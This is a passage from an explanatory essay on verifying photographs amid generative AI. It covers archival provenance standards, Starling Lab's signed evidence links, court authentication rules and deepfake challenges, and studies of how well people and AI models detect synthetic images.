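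Legitimate preservation work can also change a file. When an archive converts a photograph from an obsolete format, the new file has a different hash. PREMIS, a metadata standard for digital preservation, has fields for recording what happened, when, and which person or program did it, and for linking the new file to the old one. A reader who finds that the hashes don't match can then see why.

FADGI, a group of American federal agencies, has proposed ways to record the use of AI in the same logs. *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft it released for comment in August, distinguishes "AI-assisted" work, such as correcting colour balance, from "AI-modified" content, such as a photograph with a damaged area filled in by software. By this standard, the colour version of the 1944 classroom, with its invented faces and cups, would be AI-modified. The draft also suggests recording, where useful, that nobody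 used AI. Archives should separate what they have verified from what a source has asserted.

Fixity checks can show that a file has not changed since the archive received it, but they cannot establish what happened to it before then. A synthetic picture that has been preserved unchanged will pass these checks just as an authentic one would.

### Questions to ask before accepting a picture

The Trust in Archives Initiative, founded in 2025 by audiovisual archivists and researchers who find old footage for documentaries, has tried to help with this earlier stage. *New Tools to Support Archives in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) announced the group's toolkit on April 15. The toolkit includes questions for archivists to ask about a record's authenticity before accepting it, standard terms for describing AI-generated or altered material, and advice on dealing with technology companies.

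In *Trust in Archives Initiative*, a presentation in Warsaw a week earlier, Bedoya Huerta (2026) explains that the questions also cover material that archives already hold. The project concentrates on what archives can do now, before expensive provenance systems become widely available. It offers two additions to licensing contracts. One prohibits AI use of archival material, and the other allows limited use with disclosure, review and approval. These could matter a good deal for movement photographs, because a producer who licenses a picture of a march and has software animate it creates the kind of copy that makes people doubt the original. But the contract can bind only the producer, not people who take the picture from a website. The tools are also too new for anyone to know how many fakes they will catch.

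Murray and Sternfeld's paper, dated February 2026, is a broader call to action. Murray presented it on the Library of Congress's blog on April 14 in a post of the same title (2026). Murray and Sternfeld ask libraries, archives and museums to invest in research, work together, press technology companies for open standards, and share results quickly, including failures. They acknowledge that they don't offer concrete tools. At a minimum, they ask staff at overstretched archives to read a few articles, talk to colleagues or attend a workshop.

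An archive's catalogue remains accurate, but people arguing about a copy of a photograph on social media never see it. Murray and Sternfeld suggest that archives could supplement their records by using Content Credentials to attach a signed statement to the copies they release, though many platforms would remove it.

It is less clear how much the public has come to doubt archives. Murray and Sternfeld write that scepticism about online content "has not yet encroached upon heritage repositories". A month earlier, the memorials at former concentration camps had warned that social media users increasingly question authentic historical documents. FADGI's August draft, to which Murray also contributed, says that users view collections with growing doubt. None of the three gives figures, so they may differ in emphasis rather than reflect a change in what people believe.

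### A photograph tied to its evidence

Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI* describes an attempt to protect Christopher Morris's photographs of the American invasion of Panama in 1989. The lab is a partnership between Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, which preserves the testimony of Holocaust survivors. The Panama photographs are a small part of the nearly 700,000 pictures Morris has taken over forty years, many of them in wars. He keeps his pictures in filing cabinets that he could load into a truck within an hour if a hurricane threatened.

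The project centres on one picture, "Soldier Screaming", which shows Sergeant Raymond Cabacar during a firefight on December 22, 1989. The lab digitised 131 slides and linked them to other evidence, including a contact sheet, Morris's press credentials, stamps in his passport, pages from *Time* magazine and a recording in which he describes the sequence. The evidence also includes documents about Cabacar's actions that day, for which the army approved a medal. Each link, such as "is a contact sheet of", has its own digital signature, and the database allows additions but no overwriting. A reader can therefore trace the picture to the supporting records and see who vouched for each link.

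This is a sensible response, because a signature on a single file can't stop someone from claiming that the scene comes from another war. But the cryptography is easy to overrate. In the lab's simplified sample record, a slide's creation time is 6:14 on December 22, 1989, but the time-stamp, anchored in Bitcoin's public ledger, is from November 3, 2024. The stamp proves only that somebody had recorded the 1989 date by then. The evidence for that date is the old material itself, such as the writing on the slides' plastic frames and the issues of *Time* in other people's libraries.

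A timestamp from 2024 doesn't rule out AI generation, since good image generators already existed, but it does rule out every generator released afterwards. It will therefore become more useful as the technology improves. This gives archives good reason to timestamp their scans soon, although doing so can't repair gaps in the older records.

Starling Lab also says that if someone separates the picture from its context, the broken cryptographic link will reveal the tampering. That works for a reader who opens the lab's version, but someone who sees a screenshot with a false caption will notice nothing wrong unless they look for the archive.

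Proof that a photograph existed before the rise of AI is very good evidence that it is authentic, and authentication is harder without it. The lab quotes Manny Ahmed, head of the company OpenOrigins, who argues that media can never be proved real without such proof, and that this drives an archive's value "to zero". His claim is much too strong, because investigators authenticated the Kahrizak pictures in 2026 without proof of an early date.

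Scale is a more serious problem. The 131 slides are about one in 5,300 of Morris's pictures. Adam Silvia, a curator at the Library of Congress, says that at least one photojournalist offers the library an archive every week and that it can acquire one every five years. The library therefore receives roughly 260 offers for each acquisition, all from professionals who know whom to ask.

### Pictures kept at home

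The photograph of Eckford is easy to authenticate because a staff photographer took it, a wire agency distributed it and a university keeps the photographer's collection. A march steward who took pictures for friends may have left a shoebox of loose, undated prints. If a relative posts one and a stranger calls it AI-made, there may be no newspaper to consult. Negatives would be the best evidence to look for, since it is easier to print a synthetic image on old paper than to forge a convincing strip of old film. Without negatives, the family depends on people who recognise the street or the marchers. UNC Libraries' *A guide for determining what is and what is not appropriate for* a collection recommends gathering as much information as possible about each item and consulting local experts who can help authenticate it. This is worth doing while people who attended the march are still alive.

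Many pictures of recent movements exist only on social media. Projects such as the Syrian Archive, which preserves online documentation of the war in Syria, save copies of posts that a platform or a frightened user might later delete. A hash can show that a copy hasn't changed since the project saved it. But the chain of custody begins only with the download, so investigators have to establish by other means who took the picture and where. Keeping copies with several groups in different countries protects against loss from a raid or a failed disk, but copies of the same upload still count as a single source.

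Scans of old photographs lose the record of where they came from in much the same way. Someone saves the image from a catalogue, crops off the border and posts it without the photographer's name, and later users copy that version. An archive can sign a new scan before releasing it, but the signature would not prove that the original is authentic. For example, the Library of Congress could put a valid signature on a scan of the Grant composite.

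Volunteers can protect the most useful evidence without any cryptography by keeping film strips whole, photographing the backs of prints and writing down who gave them each box. A clipping may be the only thing that dates a print of the same picture, so they should be careful about the common advice to leave widely published newspapers and magazines out of a community collection. The UNC guide suggests leaving them out because people can often find them online, and doing so also saves space.

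## Photographs in court when fabrication is always possible

A court has to decide what a doubtful photograph proves before the trial ends, while an archive can leave the question open for a generation. Often one side in the case needs the photograph to be false. Judges have long dealt with forged documents and retouched pictures, but a lawyer can now suggest that any picture is a forgery without naming a forger or a method.

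### Getting a photograph admitted

Before a jury in an American federal court can see a photograph, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering it to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what that party says it is. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, calls this a low standard. According to the National Law Review, a party can meet it through a witness who knows the facts, a comparison with an item already authenticated, or the item's own distinctive characteristics.

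Suppose a demonstrator sues an officer for hitting her, and a bystander testifies about when and where he photographed the blow. His testimony is normally enough for the judge to admit the picture. The officer's lawyer can then cross-examine him or call a witness who saw it differently, and the jury decides how much the picture proves. Jurors may accept it as authentic and still believe that the officer was defending himself.

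Under Rule 902, a newspaper needs no witness to authenticate it. A lawyer could therefore offer a 1957 front page with Will Counts's photograph of Elizabeth Eckford, but this would prove only that the newspaper had printed the picture.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It has no juries and has flexible rules of evidence. Dashti (2026) explains in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* that article 69(4) of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, lets judges consider how relevant an item is, how much it proves and whether it would prejudice a fair trial. Judges treat reliability as part of how much an item proves, so they can admit a poorly sourced video and give it little weight.

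Even when nobody disputes that a recording is authentic, deciding how much weight to give it can be harder than authenticating it. In the trial of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the judges watched videos partly to assess whether his fighters were children, although an authentic video shows only a boy's appearance and does not establish his age.

### A challenge that costs nothing to make

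Dashti's term "synthetic doubt" means a challenge to digital evidence on the grounds that AI may have generated or altered it. Such a challenge may be justified, or it may be an attempt to exploit the liar's dividend in court, as when a commander confronted with a video of himself giving an unlawful order says that somebody cloned his voice. Even if the judges don't believe him, the claim can help him by delaying the trial, forcing both sides to hire experts and giving his supporters something to repeat outside court.

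In a hypothetical case, prosecutors have 400 pictures and clips of a crackdown, and a full forensic examination of each takes an expert two days. If the defence says in one sentence that any of them could be fabricated, examining them all could take one expert 800 working days, or more than three years.

In 2017 the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, over alleged executions recorded in videos on social media. He was killed in 2021 without standing trial, so no court tested the videos. No ICC chamber has yet decided a fully developed challenge of this kind, so Dashti's proposal is an argument about what judges should do.

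In the first of the proposal's three stages, the party offering a picture explains where it came from, how it was collected and preserved, and whether AI is known to have altered it. The detail required depends on the picture's importance to the case. In the second stage, the objector must give a concrete reason to doubt this particular picture, such as inconsistent metadata, conflicting versions or a source known for spreading manipulated material. Pointing out that deepfakes exist isn't enough, and neither is a missing Content Credential or an unexplained screenshot of a detector score.

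If the objector gives such a reason, the judges choose a response that fits the doubt, such as ordering the other side to hand over the original file, hearing an expert or giving the picture less weight. They should exclude it only in exceptional cases. If the objector gives no such reason, the judges skip the extra review, but the defence can still argue at the end of the trial that the picture proves little.

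Article 67 of the Rome Statute forbids making an accused person rebut the charges. Dashti argues that the threshold respects this because the accused has to give a reason for doubting a photograph, not prove that it was forged. He compares it to the existing rule that the defence must announce an alibi in advance. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since an alibi is a defence and a doubtful photograph is evidence. He also wants the prosecution to meet the same threshold when it challenges defence evidence.

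### Whom the threshold protects

The proposal would protect a protester's picture from challenges by an official with expensive lawyers. Without a threshold, the lawyers could demand a full examination of every image, and the protester or a small human rights group would have to pay much of the cost of responding.

It is harder to say how this would work for a poor defendant facing a real forgery. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to get somebody indicted. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why on the docket, and the fabrication became public when a judge sentenced the informant in open court for obstructing justice. Nothing public suggests that a forensic examination caught the fabrication, and nobody has established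 that AI produced it.

A defendant in that position knows that the recorded event never happened but may be unable to point to a flaw in the file. Dashti anticipates part of this problem. He would lower the threshold for an objection when the other side controls the original, and have judges consider ordering its disclosure before they reject the objection as too vague. In fairness, judges should also count a detailed sworn denial as a concrete reason, since "I was at work, and these people can confirm it" is much more specific than "this could be AI."

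Lowering the threshold creates a problem for movements, though. Dashti's list of good reasons for doubt includes missing originals, unexplained compression and a lack of corroboration for an important picture. These may be the only clues to a forgery that a poor defendant can find, but the authentic photographs of blood on the pavement in Shiraz have the same problems. Any threshold low enough for that defendant to meet will let a police lawyer challenge many bystanders' pictures. Much then depends on the third stage, and on whether judges keep the extra review short and cheap when a picture's only problem is an ordinary gap in its history.

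### Baseless accusations and a fabricated witness

American judges have already dealt with lawyers who cast doubt on digital evidence without any basis. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a 2021 case from New York State that Furman cites, defence counsel told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defendant won, but the court reversed the judgment. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the defence wanted to show jurors how easily someone could fake a text message. An appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the demonstration, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case.

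Judges sometimes let lawyers raise the possibility of AI manipulation without evidence for it. Mitchell, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes a trial in which the defence asked a government agent whether AI might have manipulated a video. The prosecution objected, and defence counsel could offer no support for the theory, but the court allowed the questions. Jurors may remember such questions even if the agent answers them well.

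In 2023, Tesla made a broader version of the argument in a California lawsuit over a fatal crash. The family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements about his cars' self-driving abilities. Tesla replied that he couldn't remember the details and that famous people like him are often the subject of deepfakes. The judge found this deeply troubling because it would let any famous person disown a recording. She provisionally ordered Musk to answer questions.

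In the best-known case of fabrication, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, plaintiffs representing themselves in a California housing dispute submitted videos of a supposed witness. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes Judge Victoria Kolakowski saying that the people in them were monotone, paused in the wrong places and seemed "generally robotic". One woman's mouth didn't match her words. According to an excerpt from the order published by EDRM, the judge could also compare the videos with another exhibit that appeared to show the same witness in a real conversation.

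One video's metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the recording device. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes the judge, who pointed out that Apple's AI features require a much newer phone. If the metadata is accurate, the phone's own AI did not cause the video's oddities, but a forger can write any phone model into a file.

Judge Kolakowski dismissed the plaintiffs' case in September 2025 and refused to reconsider in early November, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*. The dismissal should discourage others, but the fakes were crude, and a judge might not notice a better one. A frightened witness reading a prepared statement into a phone can also sound monotone and pause in odd places, so the comparison with the real conversation was safer evidence than the witness's manner.

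### Can anyone in the courtroom tell?

In *Can You Trust What You See?* (June 2026), Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef tested how well people and AI models recognise synthetic evidence. They collected 200 authentic photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. An AI model described each photograph, and six image generators each produced a version from the description, making 1,200 synthetic images.

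The 136 people who completed the experiment had no forensic training. Each judged ten authentic and ten synthetic images and could answer "unsure". Four general-purpose AI models classified all 1,400 images.

| Images | People correct | AI models correct, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic photographs | 64.2% | 100% |
| All synthetic images | 65.4% | 44.1% |
| Made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
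| Made by Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Made by GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Made by Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |

People mistook about 36% of the authentic photographs for fakes. They missed nearly the same share of fakes, so they weren't biased towards calling images fake. They did worst on authentic receipts, calling 51.3% of them synthetic, often because of creases and warping that real paper has.

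The models never called any of the 200 authentic photographs synthetic, but with so few photographs, a model's true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Yu and colleagues found a higher average rate for such models on pictures from the internet. A model's acceptance of a picture is almost no evidence that the picture is authentic, because the models also accepted about 94% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. A judge who thought a picture was equally likely to be authentic or to come from that generator should be only about 51.5% sure that it was authentic after a model accepted it.

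The people and models often made different mistakes, so combining their judgments would help somewhat, but both were wrong about 15.2% of the images. The experiment left out most of what a court would have, including testimony, case files and other exhibits, and included no protest pictures. Participants wrote nearly all their explanations in Chinese, so the results may not hold for an American jury.

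Legal training doesn't seem to help. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports that participants' accuracy on images was no better than chance and that lawyers and judges had no advantage. Participants accepted synthetic images too readily and dismissed genuine video too quickly. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, whereas Tan and colleagues found that confident people were more often correct. A judge who feels sure about a picture should probably still ask for the original file.

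### Proposed rules in the United States

The committee Furman chairs, which proposes changes to the federal rules of evidence, has drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfake claims. A party who says generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring less at the first step, a "specific, articulable basis" for the accusation.

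| Rule or proposal | What the challenger must show | What the other side must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901 now | No set requirement | Enough for a reasonable jury to find the picture authentic |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Enough evidence for a finding that AI fabricated it | That it is more likely than not authentic |
| Wang and colleagues | A specific reason to suspect AI | That it is more likely than not authentic |
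| Dashti, for the ICC | A concrete reason to doubt this picture | Whatever the judges' review requires |

The committee's draft offers the most protection against baseless accusations but the least help to a defendant who can't afford an expert. It could also weaken bystanders' testimony. According to the draft's explanatory note, once a challenger has met the first step, a witness who knows the facts won't ordinarily be enough, because the witness may honestly mistake a deepfake for a real recording. That reasoning makes sense for someone who only recognises a voice on a tape, but less so for a photographer who took the picture and can produce the phone and the neighbouring frames.

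AI-enhanced photographs would also cause problems, because the draft covers items that generative AI fabricated "in whole or in part". A lawyer might argue that this includes an authentic picture of an arrest that a phone had sharpened. A composite made by hand, like the one of General Grant, would still fall under the lower standard of Rule 901.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to propose the amendment, mainly because courts have rarely faced the problem, but to keep the draft ready. Only 15 of 931 federal judges in a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). That is less than 2%, but the figure excludes state court cases such as *Mendones* and fakes that nobody noticed.

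Judges disagree about whether they need a new rule for deepfake evidence. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that 55% of judges who had no experience with deepfakes favoured amending the rules, compared with five of the 15 who did. Fifteen judges are too small a group to show that experience affects judges' views.

The committee has also held back Rule 707, a separate proposal on evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a facial recognition match. The rule would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reached its result, and would presumably apply to a detector score offered as proof that a photograph is fake. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, thinks the existing rules can handle forgeries but sees a gap in how they cover acknowledged AI evidence. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) explains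 that no rule directly bars a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. A witness might likewise be able to repeat a chatbot's opinion that a photograph is fake.

The committee planned an October symposium on whether either rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. A month later, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

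### From a phone to a conviction

Investigators can do much to prepare a photograph for court before anyone challenges it. The Berkeley Protocol, published by the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, is the main guide to preparing online material for this use. It isn't binding law, but Dashti says it helps define what a court can reasonably expect of the party offering such evidence.

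An investigator who follows it and finds a video of police firing on a march would save the clip, the post and the surrounding page. She would record the web address, account and time, compute a hash of the file, and work on a copy so that the original stays untouched. She would trace the video's source, place and date, much as fact-checkers do, and examine the file for signs of editing. She would also consider whether using the video could endanger the people who made it or appear in it. Her notes let the defence check each step, but the hash, as in an archive, can reveal only changes made after she saved the file.

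The International Bar Association's app eyeWitness to Atrocities, launched in 2015, starts this record when someone takes the picture. It gathers much the same details as ProofMode but sends everything to a secure server, and users don't have to give their names. In September 2018 a military court in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity for attacks on villages in 2012. The evidence included photographs taken with the app. The app didn't exist in 2012, so these photographs could only show what remained years after the attacks, and the court needed other evidence to connect it to the two men.

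Ordinary phone footage can be credible evidence if the person who filmed it testifies. In May 2020 Darnella Frazier, who was 17, filmed the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The police had first described the death as a medical incident. Frazier testified at Chauvin's trial, where jurors also saw police body-camera footage, and in April 2021 they convicted him of murder. Anyone claiming that her video was a deepfake would also have had to explain the police's own recordings.

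### Why so few pictures get this far

Courts may be better than the public at rejecting false claims that a photograph is fake, even though judges and jurors are no better at recognising fakes by eye. Someone who calls a photograph AI-made on social media can ignore every reply. In court, the other side can demand reasons, call the photographer to testify and ask for the original, and a lawyer who makes things up risks a penalty. A trial also lasts long enough for a second witness or an earlier copy to turn up.

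This protection is weaker in a criminal trial of an officer, because jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. The officer's lawyer only needs to persuade them that the picture might be fake. Court procedure also can't do much about jurors who don't want to believe the evidence, like those who acquitted Emmett Till's killers.

Most pictures of injustice never reach a court. Somebody has to bring a case, and prosecutors may be reluctant to charge police officers they work with. In Iran, the courts that might have examined the January videos were sending people to prison for filming. Iran hasn't joined the Rome Statute, so the ICC generally couldn't act without Iran's consent or a referral from the UN Security Council. Even where a court is willing to hear a case, an anonymous photographer may have to choose between testifying and staying safe. Many people take such pictures to change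 the minds of voters, editors or foreign governments rather than to convict anyone. Most people who saw Hudson's photograph from Birmingham or Nzima's from Soweto saw it in a newspaper, where they couldn't question the photographer or ask to see the next frame.
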